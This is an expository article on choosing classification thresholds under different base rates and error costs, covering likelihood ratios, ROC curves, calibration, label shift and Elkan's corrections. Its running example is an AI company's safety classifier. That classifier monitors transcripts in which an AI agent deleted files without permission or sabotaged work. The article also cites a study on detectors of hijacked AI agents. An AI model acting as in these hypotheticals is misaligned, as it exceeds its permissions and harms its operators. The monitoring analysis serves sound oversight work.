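# Base rates and decision thresholds: how the best cut-off depends on how common the target is, and what balanced test sets change

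## Scores, thresholds, error rates and base rates

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as sick and healthy, fraudulent and legitimate, or unsafe and safe. Most classifiers first give each case a score. A higher score is stronger evidence that the case belongs to the class of interest, called the positive class. The classifier then flags every case whose score reaches a threshold and passes the rest. Choosing the threshold is separate from building the score, and where to set it depends on facts that the score does not contain, including how common positive cases are. This frequency is called the base rate, or prevalence, and is written here as π.

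People often choose and test a threshold on one set of cases and then use it on another, which causes trouble when the base rates differ. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, observe that many medical scores come from training data with a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than clinics see. The same mismatch arises with safety classifiers, which flag unsafe inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model. If one transcript in a thousand is unsafe, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about two unsafe ones, too few to measure what fraction of unsafe transcripts the classifier catches. Developers therefore have good reason to collect unsafe cases on purpose.

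### One classifier in two populations

Take a company that wants to find the transcripts in which its AI model did something unsafe, for instance deleted files that it had no permission to touch. Its test set holds 1,000 unsafe transcripts and 1,000 safe ones. A set with equal numbers of both classes is a balanced evaluation set. The company picks a threshold, runs its safety classifier and gets this table:

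| Balanced set | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 950 | 1,050 | 2,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe transcripts that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The other 10% is the miss rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe transcripts that the classifier flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Medical writers call the TPR sensitivity and 1 − FPR specificity, while computer scientists usually call the TPR recall. Each of these rates is calculated from one row of the table. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are unsafe, so it is calculated from a column, and in this set it is 900 of 950, or 94.7%.

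Now the company runs the classifier on a million transcripts from ordinary use, where the base rate is 0.1%. The classifier and threshold are the same, and we assume the TPR and FPR are too.

| Ordinary use | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

The row of unsafe transcripts has not changed at all. The row of safe ones is 999 times as long, and its false alarms have grown in step, so precision drops to 900 of 50,850, about 1.8%. The reviewer now has to open some 56 flagged transcripts to find one that is unsafe. (The unflagged pile, on the other hand, has become much more reassuring. Nearly one in ten of its transcripts was unsafe in the balanced set, against about one in 9,500 in ordinary use.)

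A better classifier reduces the drop in precision but does not prevent it. Mathigon's *Likelihood Ratio Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a classifier that detects 99% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives. When 0.1% of the population is positive, its precision is about 9%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not reveal the problem. It rises from 92.5% in the balanced set to 95.0% in ordinary use, where a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the TPR and 1 − FPR, is 92.5% in both populations, and Youden's J, which is TPR − FPR, is 0.85 in both. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*, so the two measures rank classifiers and thresholds identically.

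### What a flag is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio separates the part of this arithmetic that belongs to the classifier from the part that belongs to the population. For any score, it is the number of times more probable that score is among positive cases than among negative ones. One can compute it for a flag as well: a flag from the company's classifier is 90/5 = 18 times as probable for an unsafe transcript as for a safe one. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then reads

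odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence,

where the odds before the evidence are π/(1 − π). In the balanced set those odds are 1 to 1, so a flag makes them 18 to 1, which is the 94.7% from the table. At a base rate of 10% the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 2 to 1, a precision of 67%. At 1% the precision is 15%, and at 0.1% the odds end at 18 to 999, or 1.8%. The flag carries the same weight each time, but it has a heavier load to move. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University draw the practical consequence: the rarer the positive class, the stronger the evidence must be before it justifies a flag.

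How strong the evidence can get depends on how noisy the score is, meaning how much the scores of the two classes overlap. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) illustrates this with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. Because the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. A threshold of 1 gives a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16%. Raising it to 2.5 reduces the FPR to 1% but also reduces the TPR to 31%. Lowering it to −0.5 catches 99% of positives but also flags 69% of negatives.

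With these two curves, a flag at threshold 1 is stronger evidence of the target than a score of exactly 1. A score of exactly 1 is equally probable in both classes, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it provides no evidence about the class. A flag has a likelihood ratio of about 5 because the flagged group includes all the cases that score well above 1. For a decision about moving the threshold slightly, the relevant likelihood ratio is the one at the threshold, because only cases with scores near it would be classified differently.

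Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. According to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, engineers first used these plots before and during the Second World War to tell true radar echoes from false blips. The plots later became part of signal detection theory, the study of how a detector separates signals from noise. The psychologist John Swets helped bring that theory into research on perception and later into medical diagnosis.

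The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random scores, 1 for perfect separation and 0.92 for the two bell curves. Like the TPR and FPR, it does not depend on the base rate, so a detector can have a good AUROC and very low precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a detector of AI agents taken over by an attacker had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision at the threshold under study was 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks.

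### Calibration and costs

Some classifiers produce scores that people can read as probabilities. These scores are calibrated if they match the actual frequency of positives, so that 90% of transcripts with a score of 0.9 are unsafe. Calibration is separate from how well the scores rank cases. A forecast that gives every case the base rate as its score is perfectly calibrated but, as Flores and colleagues remark, useless for guiding decisions. Halving every score ruins calibration but does not change the AUROC.

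Calibration also holds only for a particular population. Suppose the company's scores are calibrated on the balanced set. A score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 1, and because the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio of that score is 9. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%, so reading it as 90% overstates the probability by a factor of about 100.

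Deciding what to flag takes more than correct probabilities, because the two errors seldom do equal harm. A miss may leave an agent's sabotage undiscovered, while a false alarm may take up ten minutes of a reviewer's time. The cost ratio, C_FN / C_FP, is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much more. Together, the cost ratio and the base rate determine how high the likelihood ratio must be to justify a flag.

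### When only the base rate changes

The second table is based on the assumption that the TPR and FPR stay at 90% and 5%. This assumption holds under base-rate shift, where the base rate differs between two populations but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. For the company, this means that unsafe transcripts from ordinary use have the same distribution of scores as the 1,000 unsafe transcripts in the test set, and the same is true of safe transcripts. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes the shift as simply a change in the proportions in which the two classes mix.

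Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term label shift for a change in the base rate that leaves the cases within each class looking the same. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) also lists the names prior probability shift and target shift. The usual definition concerns the cases themselves, not their scores. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a classifier trained in August to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients had it. In January the unchanged classifier flags 5% of patients. If X-rays of patients with pneumonia look as they did in August, and so do X-rays of patients without it, only the proportion of patients with pneumonia can have changed. The classifier uses only the X-ray, so it must still flag the same share of each group. As *Binary Quantification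 and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes, a TPR and an FPR measured before the shift therefore remain good estimates after it.

The rival assumption, covariate shift, is that the mix of X-rays changes while the probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray stays the same. The two assumptions conflict in an epidemic. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose only input is whether the patient coughs. A cough is a weak sign of pneumonia in normal times and a much stronger one in an epidemic, although the disease causes coughs just as often as before. This pattern fits base-rate shift but not covariate shift. Whether base-rate shift fits a given application is an empirical question. Fawcett and Flach, replying to critics of ROC analysis, expect it to hold in some types of domain and not in others.

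### Three meanings of "robust to the base rate"

People who call a classifier or a measure robust to the base rate may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that the measured performance does not change. Under base-rate shift, this is true of the TPR, FPR, balanced accuracy, Youden's J and AUROC, but not of precision or accuracy. This holds at every threshold, whether or not the threshold is a good choice.

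The threshold with the lowest expected cost generally changes with prevalence, even when the ROC curve stays the same. Kaivanto and Steel show this for one idealised tuberculosis test, with fixed error costs, at the prevalence found in different places. At the US prevalence of 0.05%, the best threshold flags about 2% of healthy people. At the 0.87% prevalence of Lusaka province in Zambia, it flags about 78% of them.

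Or they may mean that a fixed threshold still performs acceptably, even if another would now do better. Whether it does depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Assume that only errors do harm. In a million ordinary transcripts, the company's classifier prevents 900 misses and causes 49,950 false alarms, so it is better than no classifier only if a miss is more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm. On the balanced set, it was worth using even if a miss was only a tenth as bad as a false alarm. If the company considers a miss as bad as 1,000 wasted reviews, the classifier is still worth using despite its precision of 1.8%, though another threshold might do better. If it considers a miss only as bad as 20 wasted reviews, it should switch the classifier off or move the threshold.

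There are three views on how to choose a threshold when the base rate in use is unknown or differs from the test set's. Elkan holds that the choice must use the base rate in the population where the classifier will be used, together with the costs of errors, because the expected cost of a flag depends on both. Collot and colleagues, who need classifiers to compare how often different AI models misbehave, argue for choosing both the classifier and its threshold by balanced accuracy or Youden's J, because the base rate does not affect these measures. The third view, which goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in the 1930s, is that one can choose a threshold soundly without knowing the base rate, for example by capping the FPR and catching as many positives as the cap allows, or by guarding against the worst base rate that could occur.

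## How the best threshold moves with the base rate, the costs and the noise

The three views differ on which base rate to use, or whether to use one at all, but each leads to a rule that compares the likelihood ratio of a case's score with a fixed number. If the aim is the lowest expected cost, a short calculation gives that number.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

Mota (2023), in *Decision Theory*, a set of lecture slides, starts from the fact that the expected cost of a classifier is an average over cases. One can therefore minimise it by choosing the cheaper decision for each case separately. Let p be the probability that a case with score x is positive. Passing the case does harm only if it is positive, so the expected cost of passing it is p·C_FN. Flagging it does harm only if it is negative, at an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

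p/(1 − p) > C_FP / C_FN.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the likelihood ratio L(x) multiplied by the prior odds π/(1 − π). Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the rule:

flag when L(x) > (1 − π)C_FP / (πC_FN).

For the company with one unsafe transcript in a thousand, the right-hand side is 999 divided by the cost ratio. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 wasted reviews, the company should flag any transcript whose score has a likelihood ratio above about 1. If a miss is only as bad as 20 wasted reviews, it should require a likelihood ratio above about 50.

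The two costs in the rule are what each error costs beyond the correct decision on the same case. Kaivanto and Steel give a worked example with published figures for lead poisoning. A missed case costs $6,159, but a detected case still costs $4,361 in medical care and lost human capital, so the miss adds $1,798. A false alarm costs $168 and a correct negative $63, so the false alarm adds $105. At a prevalence of 12%, the required likelihood ratio is (0.88/0.12) × (105/1,798), or 0.43. A doctor should therefore act even on a result that is somewhat more typical of healthy people. Leaving out the costs of correct decisions would lower the required ratio to 0.20 and flag too many people.

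The best threshold can also be found on the ROC curve, at the point where the slope equals the right-hand side of the rule. This works because the slope at any threshold is the likelihood ratio there: lowering the threshold slightly raises the true positive rate and the false positive rate in that ratio. When positives are rare or false alarms are costly, the best point lies near the lower left corner, where the classifier flags few cases of either class.

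Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds that a case is positive are the log of its likelihood ratio plus the log of the prior odds. As *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) notes, a change in the base rate adds the same constant to every case's log-odds and leaves the cases in the same order. (The same constant also corrects calibrated probabilities for a new base rate.) Only the best place to cut the ranking changes. To find that place on the score's scale, we need to know how quickly the likelihood ratio rises with the score, which depends on the noise.

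### Normal scores with equal spread

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in each class. Negatives have mean μ0, positives have a higher mean μ1, and both have standard deviation σ. The log of the likelihood ratio is then

ln L(x) = (x − μ0)²/2σ² − (x − μ1)²/2σ².

The x² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line:

ln L(x) = [(μ1 − μ0)/σ²] · [x − (μ0 + μ1)/2].

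Setting this equal to the log of the right-hand side of the rule and solving for x gives the best threshold:

t* = (μ0 + μ1)/2 + [σ²/(μ1 − μ0)] · ln[(1 − π)C_FP / (πC_FN)].

The first term is the midpoint between the two means. The second is how far the base rate and the costs move the threshold from that midpoint. Mota gives an example with means 0 and 1, σ = 1, a base rate of 5% and misses 25 times as costly as false alarms. The required likelihood ratio is 19/25 = 0.76. The threshold is 0.23, below the midpoint of 0.5, because the high cost of a miss slightly outweighs the rarity of positives.

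With means 0 and 2 and equal costs, the formula reduces to 1 + (σ²/2) · ln[(1 − π)/π]. The table gives the best threshold for three levels of noise.

| Noise σ | AUROC | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% | π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 2.10 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1 | 5.39 | 10.2 | 14.8 |

At a base rate of 50%, the threshold is 1 for every σ. At a base rate of 1%, it moves by about half a point if the score is precise and by more than nine points if it is noisy.

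### Why noise multiplies the effect of the base rate

A fall in the base rate from 50% to 1% multiplies the odds against a positive by 99. To compensate, a case needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, or 4.6 on the log scale. This requirement is the same for every classifier, but the increase in score needed to meet it differs. By the straight-line formula, each extra point of score adds (μ1 − μ0)/σ² to the log likelihood ratio. With means 0 and 2, that is 8 for σ = 0.5, 2 for σ = 1 and 0.5 for σ = 2. Dividing 4.6 by these rates gives the table's shifts of 0.57, 2.30 and 9.19.

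Some of this growth is only a matter of units, since noisier scores are more spread out. Psychologists remove it by measuring everything in standard deviations, and they write d′ for the separation of the two means, (μ1 − μ0)/σ. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* then gives the best shift as the log of the required likelihood ratio divided by d′. For the three classifiers above, d′ is 4, 2 and 1, and the shifts are 1.15, 2.30 and 4.60 standard deviations. The shift still grows with noise, but in proportion to σ instead of σ². *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys detecting targets, computes the best shift at every value of d′ for a given target frequency and set of rewards, and calls the resulting curve the "line of optimal response".

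As σ goes to 0, the shift vanishes and t* returns to the midpoint at any base rate strictly between 0 and 1. Almost every case then has overwhelming evidence for one class or the other, so odds of 99 to 1 hardly matter. Almost any threshold between the two means would work as well as the midpoint. The Carnegie Mellon University notes describe the exact version of this limit, in which the two classes share no scores and one can classify every case with certainty, whatever the base rate.

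At the opposite extreme, the best rule almost ignores the score. The next table shows the results for a million cases at π = 1% with equal costs. A classifier that never flagged anything would make 10,000 errors, all misses.

| Noise σ | Best threshold | TPR | FPR | Errors at best threshold | Errors at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 80% | 0.08% | 2,800 | 22,800 |
| 1 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 9,500 | 158,700 |
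| 2 | 10.2 | 0.002% | 0.00002% | 10,000 | 308,500 |

With σ = 2, a threshold of 10.2 flags less than one case in the million. Scores high enough to overcome odds of 99 to 1 practically never occur, so the best policy is to assume that everything is negative. The middle row is perhaps more surprising. Its classifier has an AUROC of 0.92, yet if misses and false alarms cost the same, the best use of it prevents only about 5% of the errors that come from never flagging. (At a base rate of 50%, the noisiest score would still be worth following, since neither class starts ahead.)

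As the noise decreases, the values in the FPR column rise from almost zero to 0.05% and then to 0.08%, before falling to about 0.0002% at σ = 0.25. Kaivanto and Steel find the same pattern when they plot the best TPR and FPR for classifiers of increasing quality, holding the required likelihood ratio fixed at a value above 1. When positives are rare, a weak classifier should flag hardly anything. As the classifier improves, it should flag more, so its false alarms at first increase. A company that improves its classifier and resets the threshold correctly may therefore see more false alarms than before.

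One simple way to adapt a classifier to new, unlabelled data after deployment is to move the threshold to the average score. The formula shows that when the base rate changes, this moves the threshold in the wrong direction. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that under base-rate shift it does worse than leaving the threshold alone. In the example with means 0 and 2, a fall in the base rate from 50% to 1% lowers the average score from 1 to 0.02. With σ = 1, a threshold there would flag almost half of all negatives, while the best threshold has risen to 3.30. Moving the threshold to the average would be right if every score had drifted down by the same amount, for instance because someone recalibrated the instrument, but the average score alone is not enough to tell such a drift from a change in the base rate.

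### How costs offset the base rate

The base rate and the costs appear in the formula for t* only as a product. The log of that product is ln[(1 − π)/π] + ln(C_FP/C_FN), so their effects add on the score's scale. At π = 1%, the odds against a positive are 99 to 1. If a miss is also 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio is 1, its log is 0, and t* returns to 1 for every σ.

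Kaivanto and Steel's tuberculosis example combines a low base rate with a high cost ratio. They take a miss to be 400 times as costly as a false alarm and use curves with means 0 and 1 and σ = 1. The two influences cancel at a prevalence of 1 in 401, about 0.25%. At their figure for Romania, 0.12%, which is below this point, the required likelihood ratio is 2.12 and the best threshold is about 1.25. At that threshold, the test catches 40% of the sick and flags 10% of the healthy. In Lusaka province, where the prevalence is above the cancelling point, the best threshold falls to about −0.76, below the average score of a healthy person.

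They also call the base rate a much more powerful lever than error costs, and argue that at extreme base rates any finite change in costs becomes inconsequential. The formula supports a narrower claim, that at extreme base rates a given change in costs affects few decisions, because the threshold is so far out that few cases score near it. The threshold itself still moves by the same amount. With means 0 and 2 and σ = 1, a tenfold change in the cost ratio moves it by 1.15 points, whether the base rate is 10% or one in a million. Either the base rate or the cost ratio can be extreme enough to outweigh a given value of the other.

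Since only the product matters, one can also work backwards from a threshold already in use to the costs that would justify it. An FPR of 5% is the usual significance level in many sciences. With means 0 and 2 and σ = 1, it corresponds to a threshold of 1.64, where the likelihood ratio is 3.63. If both errors are equally bad, this threshold is best only when about 22% of cases are positive. At π = 1%, it is best only if a miss is 27 times as bad as a false alarm.

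Inferring the relative costs of errors from a threshold can have moral implications. Kaivanto and Steel cite a finding that tuberculosis was 15 times as frequent in the prisons of Rio de Janeiro state as in its general population. They argue that if a clinic uses the same threshold for prisoners as for everyone else, this can be interpreted as placing a lower value on prisoners' lives. Under the rule, the clinic acts as if a missed case in prison mattered about a fifteenth as much as one outside, unless false alarms do correspondingly more harm in prison.

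### When the two classes have different spreads

ln L(x) is a straight line only when the two classes have the same σ. When the spreads differ, the x² terms don't cancel and ln L(x) is a parabola. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives the general form, in which the base rates and payoffs affect only the constant term. Changing the base rate therefore moves the parabola up or down without changing its shape. Because a parabola can cross the same level twice, the best rule usually has two cut-offs. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) covers scores with many dimensions and includes pairs of parallel or crossing planes among the possible boundaries. With a single score, such a pair becomes two points.

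Suppose negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while positives have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. With equal costs and a base rate of 50%, the best rule flags scores above 1.24 or below −2.57. Very low scores suggest a positive because the positives' wider curve has heavier tails on both sides. At a base rate of 1%, the cut-offs move outwards to 3.32 and −4.65.

If the spreads are swapped, to 2 for negatives and 1 for positives, the best rule at a 50% base rate flags only scores between 0.76 and 4.57. The likelihood ratio peaks at about 3.9, at a score of 2.67, so with equal costs and a base rate below about 20%, no score justifies a flag.

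A single threshold is still often a reasonable approximation. *Quantum-optical sensing and target detection* (2024) uses one between the two means when the spreads are unequal, and acknowledges that it is suboptimal. In the first of the two examples above, the lower cut-off catches an extra 1.1% of positives but wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of negatives, so at a base rate of 50% it improves accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The normal curve may also describe the far tails badly, so it is worth checking in the data whether very low scores really are suspicious.

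### When severity is continuous

So far every case has belonged to one of two separate classes, but such classes often come from dividing a continuous quantity. For example, an agent may delete one temporary file or an entire database, and someone has to decide how much harm counts as unsafe. The same problem arises when products are tested against a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) gives the example of waste water that may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. The instrument measures the concentration with some error, and the inspector must use the reading to decide whether the water is within the limit.

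Let true severity be normally distributed across cases with mean m and variance τ². The score equals the true severity plus independent normal noise of variance σ², and a case is unsafe if its true severity exceeds c. Here σ covers only measurement error, whereas in the first model it covered all variation in score within a class, including real differences between cases. One way to reduce measurement error could be to score each case several times and average the results.

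Given a score x, the true severity again has a normal distribution. Its mean is a weighted average of the score and the population mean:

(τ²x + σ²m)/(τ² + σ²).

The noisier the score, the more weight goes to m. With equal costs, one should flag a case when it is more likely than not to be unsafe, which happens when this weighted average exceeds c. Solving for x gives the cut-off:

x > c + (σ²/τ²)(c − m).

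If c = 2, m = 0 and τ = 1, then 2.3% of cases are unsafe. The cut-off is 4 with σ = 1 and 2.5 with σ = 0.5. With σ = 1, a case that scores 3 passes even though the limit is 2, because severities near 1 are far more common than severities near 3. A score of 3 therefore comes more often from a milder case with an upward error than from one that really is that severe. At this noise level, cases that score 3 have an average true severity of only 1.5, and a case that scores exactly 2 has only an 8% probability of being unsafe.

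The factor (c − m)/τ² is the rate at which the log density of severity falls at c. The cut-off is c plus the noise variance times this rate. The base rate therefore matters only to the extent that it varies with how steeply the density falls around the limit.

If the distribution is flat, cases are equally common just above and just below the limit. Scores that are too high then balance scores that are too low, and the cut-off stays at c, provided that the noise is small compared with the distance from the limit to either end of the distribution. For example, if severities are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the limit is 8, the cut-off is 8 even though only 20% of cases are unsafe. The noise term also disappears when m = c, which means the normal distribution is centred on the limit and half the cases are unsafe.

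### Unequal costs bring the noise back

These results hold for equal costs. With other costs, one should flag a case when the probability that it is unsafe reaches k = C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). Under a flat distribution the true severity, given the score, has a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation σ. The probability that it exceeds c is Φ((x − c)/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The cut-off is therefore

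c + σΦ⁻¹(k),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For k = 50% the second term is 0. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, k is 1% and Φ⁻¹(k) is −2.33. With c = 2, the cut-off is then 0.84 for σ = 0.5 and −0.33 for σ = 1. The noise now enters through σ instead of σ², and it lowers the cut-off because caution favours flagging.

JCGM applies the same formula to a manufacturer that must be confident in its product. A metal drinks container has to withstand a pressure of 490 kilopascals, and the measurement has a standard uncertainty of 8.6. To be 99% sure that the container meets the requirement, an inspector needs a reading of about 510. Halving the uncertainty would lower the required reading to 500. Metrologists call the gap between the limit and the cut-off a guard band. The calculation treats prior information about the containers as negligible compared with the measurement, which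 in effect assumes a flat prior distribution.

When severity is normal and costs are unequal, both adjustments apply. The cut-off is c + (σ²/τ²)(c − m) + Φ⁻¹(k)·σ√(1 + σ²/τ²). With c = 2, m = 0, τ = 1, σ = 1 and a cost ratio of 99, the rarity of severe cases raises the cut-off to 4 and the costs then lower it to 0.71.

### What balanced or uniform data remove

In the model with two normal classes of equal spread, noise affects the best threshold unless (1 − π)C_FP = πC_FN, when the base rate and the costs cancel. Balanced data with equal costs satisfy this condition, as does a base rate of 1% with a cost ratio C_FN/C_FP of 99. Someone who chooses a threshold on balanced or uniform data can therefore easily conclude that noise does not matter. But if the data are balanced and the cost ratio is 99, the best threshold for means 0 and 2 is 0.43 at σ = 0.5, −1.30 at σ = 1 and −8.19 at σ = 2.

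In the continuous model, the best cut-off can still depend on the noise when a test set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases and the costs are equal. Suppose a developer draws cases from the population with m = 0, τ = 1 and c = 2, and keeps equal numbers from each side of the limit. The unsafe cases have an average severity of about 2.4, just above the limit, while the safe ones average about 0, far below it. The best cut-off on this set is 1.38 for σ = 0.5 and 1.17 for σ = 1, and it approaches 2 only as the noise disappears. At k = 50%, the best cut-off is independent of the noise only if severities are spread symmetrically around c, or evenly over a range that is wide compared with the noise.

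Even where noise doesn't affect the best threshold, this holds only for data with the same class mix. With two normal classes centred at 0 and 2 and equal costs, the best threshold on a balanced set is 1 for both a precise score and a noisy one. This midpoint also minimises the worst-case error rate over all possible base rates. But if the classifier is used where 1% of cases are positive, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is 0.57 points higher for σ = 0.5 and 9.19 points higher for σ = 2.

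## The view that the threshold must use the deployment base rate

Decision theorists and researchers in cost-sensitive learning (the branch of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal cost) conclude from results like these that a threshold should be chosen for the population in which the classifier will be used. A threshold that is best on a balanced set minimises costs for a population in which half the cases are targets, which is not the population the classifier's users will encounter.

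### Costs set the cut-off and the base rate sets the probability

In Elkan's version of the argument, costs and base rates enter at different points. Flagging is cheaper once p, the probability that the case is positive, exceeds the cut-off

p* = C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

The base rate does not appear in the formula for the threshold. A company that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should flag every transcript with at least a 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) probability of being unsafe, whether half of all transcripts are unsafe or one in a thousand.

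When costs differ from case to case, so does the cut-off. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. Approving a transaction loses the bank the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns it 2% of the amount otherwise. Approving a fraudulent $100 transaction therefore leaves the bank $120 worse off than refusing it, and refusing a legitimate one leaves it $22 worse off than approving it, so the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%. For a $1,000 transaction, the cut-off is 3.8%.

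The base rate still matters, because p must be the probability of fraud among the transactions the bank actually handles. If the bank trained its model on data in which half the transactions were fraudulent, a 3.8% threshold would lead it to refuse many honest customers.

### Converting a probability to a new base rate

Elkan's Theorem 2 gives the correction. Let p be the correct probability for a case in a population with base rate b. In a population with base rate b′, and with the same distribution of cases within each class, the correct probability is

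p′ = b′(p − pb)/(b − pb + b′p − bb′).

The formula is easier to follow in odds:

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

Dividing the posterior odds by the old prior odds gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that by the new prior odds gives the new posterior odds. Elkan notes that the proof uses only the ratio of the case's probabilities within the two classes, which p and b determine. There is no need to estimate either probability separately, which would be hard for something as complicated as a transcript.

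Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives a case a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, and the probability is 8.3%. The same correction lowers 99% to 50% and 99.9% to 91%. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, only cases that the classifier originally scored above 99% are worth flagging.

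Elkan also says that a training set with 50% positives is reasonable when the base rate is unknown at training time. He treats this as a convenient starting point that still needs a correction, and his next sentence is about using Theorem 2 later to compute probabilities that are correct for the population at hand.

The blog post *Adjusting for base rates* implements the correction in a few lines of code and reports good calibration afterwards, except when the classifier ranks cases little better than chance. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives a version for any number of classes.

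### Moving the threshold, correcting the probability or reweighting the data

A company with a classifier trained on balanced data can make the best decisions in three ways when the base rate in use is 1% and error costs are equal. It can leave the probabilities alone and raise the cut-off from 50% to 99%. It can also keep the cut-off at 50% and either convert each probability by Theorem 2 or retrain the classifier with every negative case counted 99 times. If the probabilities are right, each method flags exactly the cases with a likelihood ratio above 99.

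The factor of 99 comes from Elkan's Theorem 1. To make a learning method that cuts at p₀ behave as if it cut at p*, one multiplies the number of negative training cases by

[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀].

With p* = 99% and p₀ = 50%, this is 99.

By the same equivalence, if the company makes no correction, it implicitly sets a ratio of error costs. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) describes wrong class weights as an implicit difference in costs. A classifier from balanced data that keeps its 50% cut-off at a base rate of 1% flags every case whose true probability exceeds 1%, which is the right policy if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same cut-off implies a ratio of 999, even though the company's view of the errors has not changed. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) also notes that resampling the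 training data in effect imposes different error costs. It describes the common practice of setting the probability cut-off equal to the base rate, which flags every case with a likelihood ratio above 1 and therefore implies the same cost ratio.

Real learning methods follow the equivalence only approximately. For logistic regression the approximation can be very good. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* finds that reweighting the data changes almost nothing except the intercept, the constant added to every case's log-odds. Decision trees follow the equivalence less consistently. Elkan shows that changing the class balance has little effect on how a tree grows but can have a large effect on pruning, the later step that removes branches. When positives are rare, a standard program may prune the tree to a single node that classifies every case as negative. He advises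 training on the data as they are, avoiding heavy pruning, and accounting for costs afterwards through the cut-off.

Later evidence on logistic regression supports that order of work. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, training on rebalanced data did not improve the AUROC, but it made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class, increasingly so as the class became rarer. A doctor who relied on such a model might refer patients with ovarian tumours to specialised surgery too readily.

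Rebalancing can also cause errors that Theorem 2 can't correct. Elkan warns that one must change the number of negatives without changing their distribution, and the same applies to positives. Randomly deleting cases meets this condition, but SMOTE, a popular method that creates new positives by interpolating between real ones, does not. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied the prior correction to tree-based classifiers after SMOTE and found that the average calibration error rose slightly, from 0.090 to 0.096. The AUROC stayed at 0.863 because the correction preserves the ranking.

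Test data can also be reweighted to match the deployment base rate. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) argues that an evaluation should use the class mix of the population where the classifier will be used. If the test set is balanced and the base rate is 1%, each positive should count as 0.02 cases and each negative as 1.98. An analyst who applies these weights before adding up the costs can still use a balanced test set to compare thresholds for deployment.

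### Judging a classifier by its consequences

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a threshold is meant to produce good decisions, the same standard should apply to the measures for comparing classifiers. The paper scores a classifier by its expected regret, the cost of its errors relative to perfect decisions. It shows that a calibrated classifier minimises regret when its cut-off equals the relative cost of a false alarm, which is Elkan's p*.

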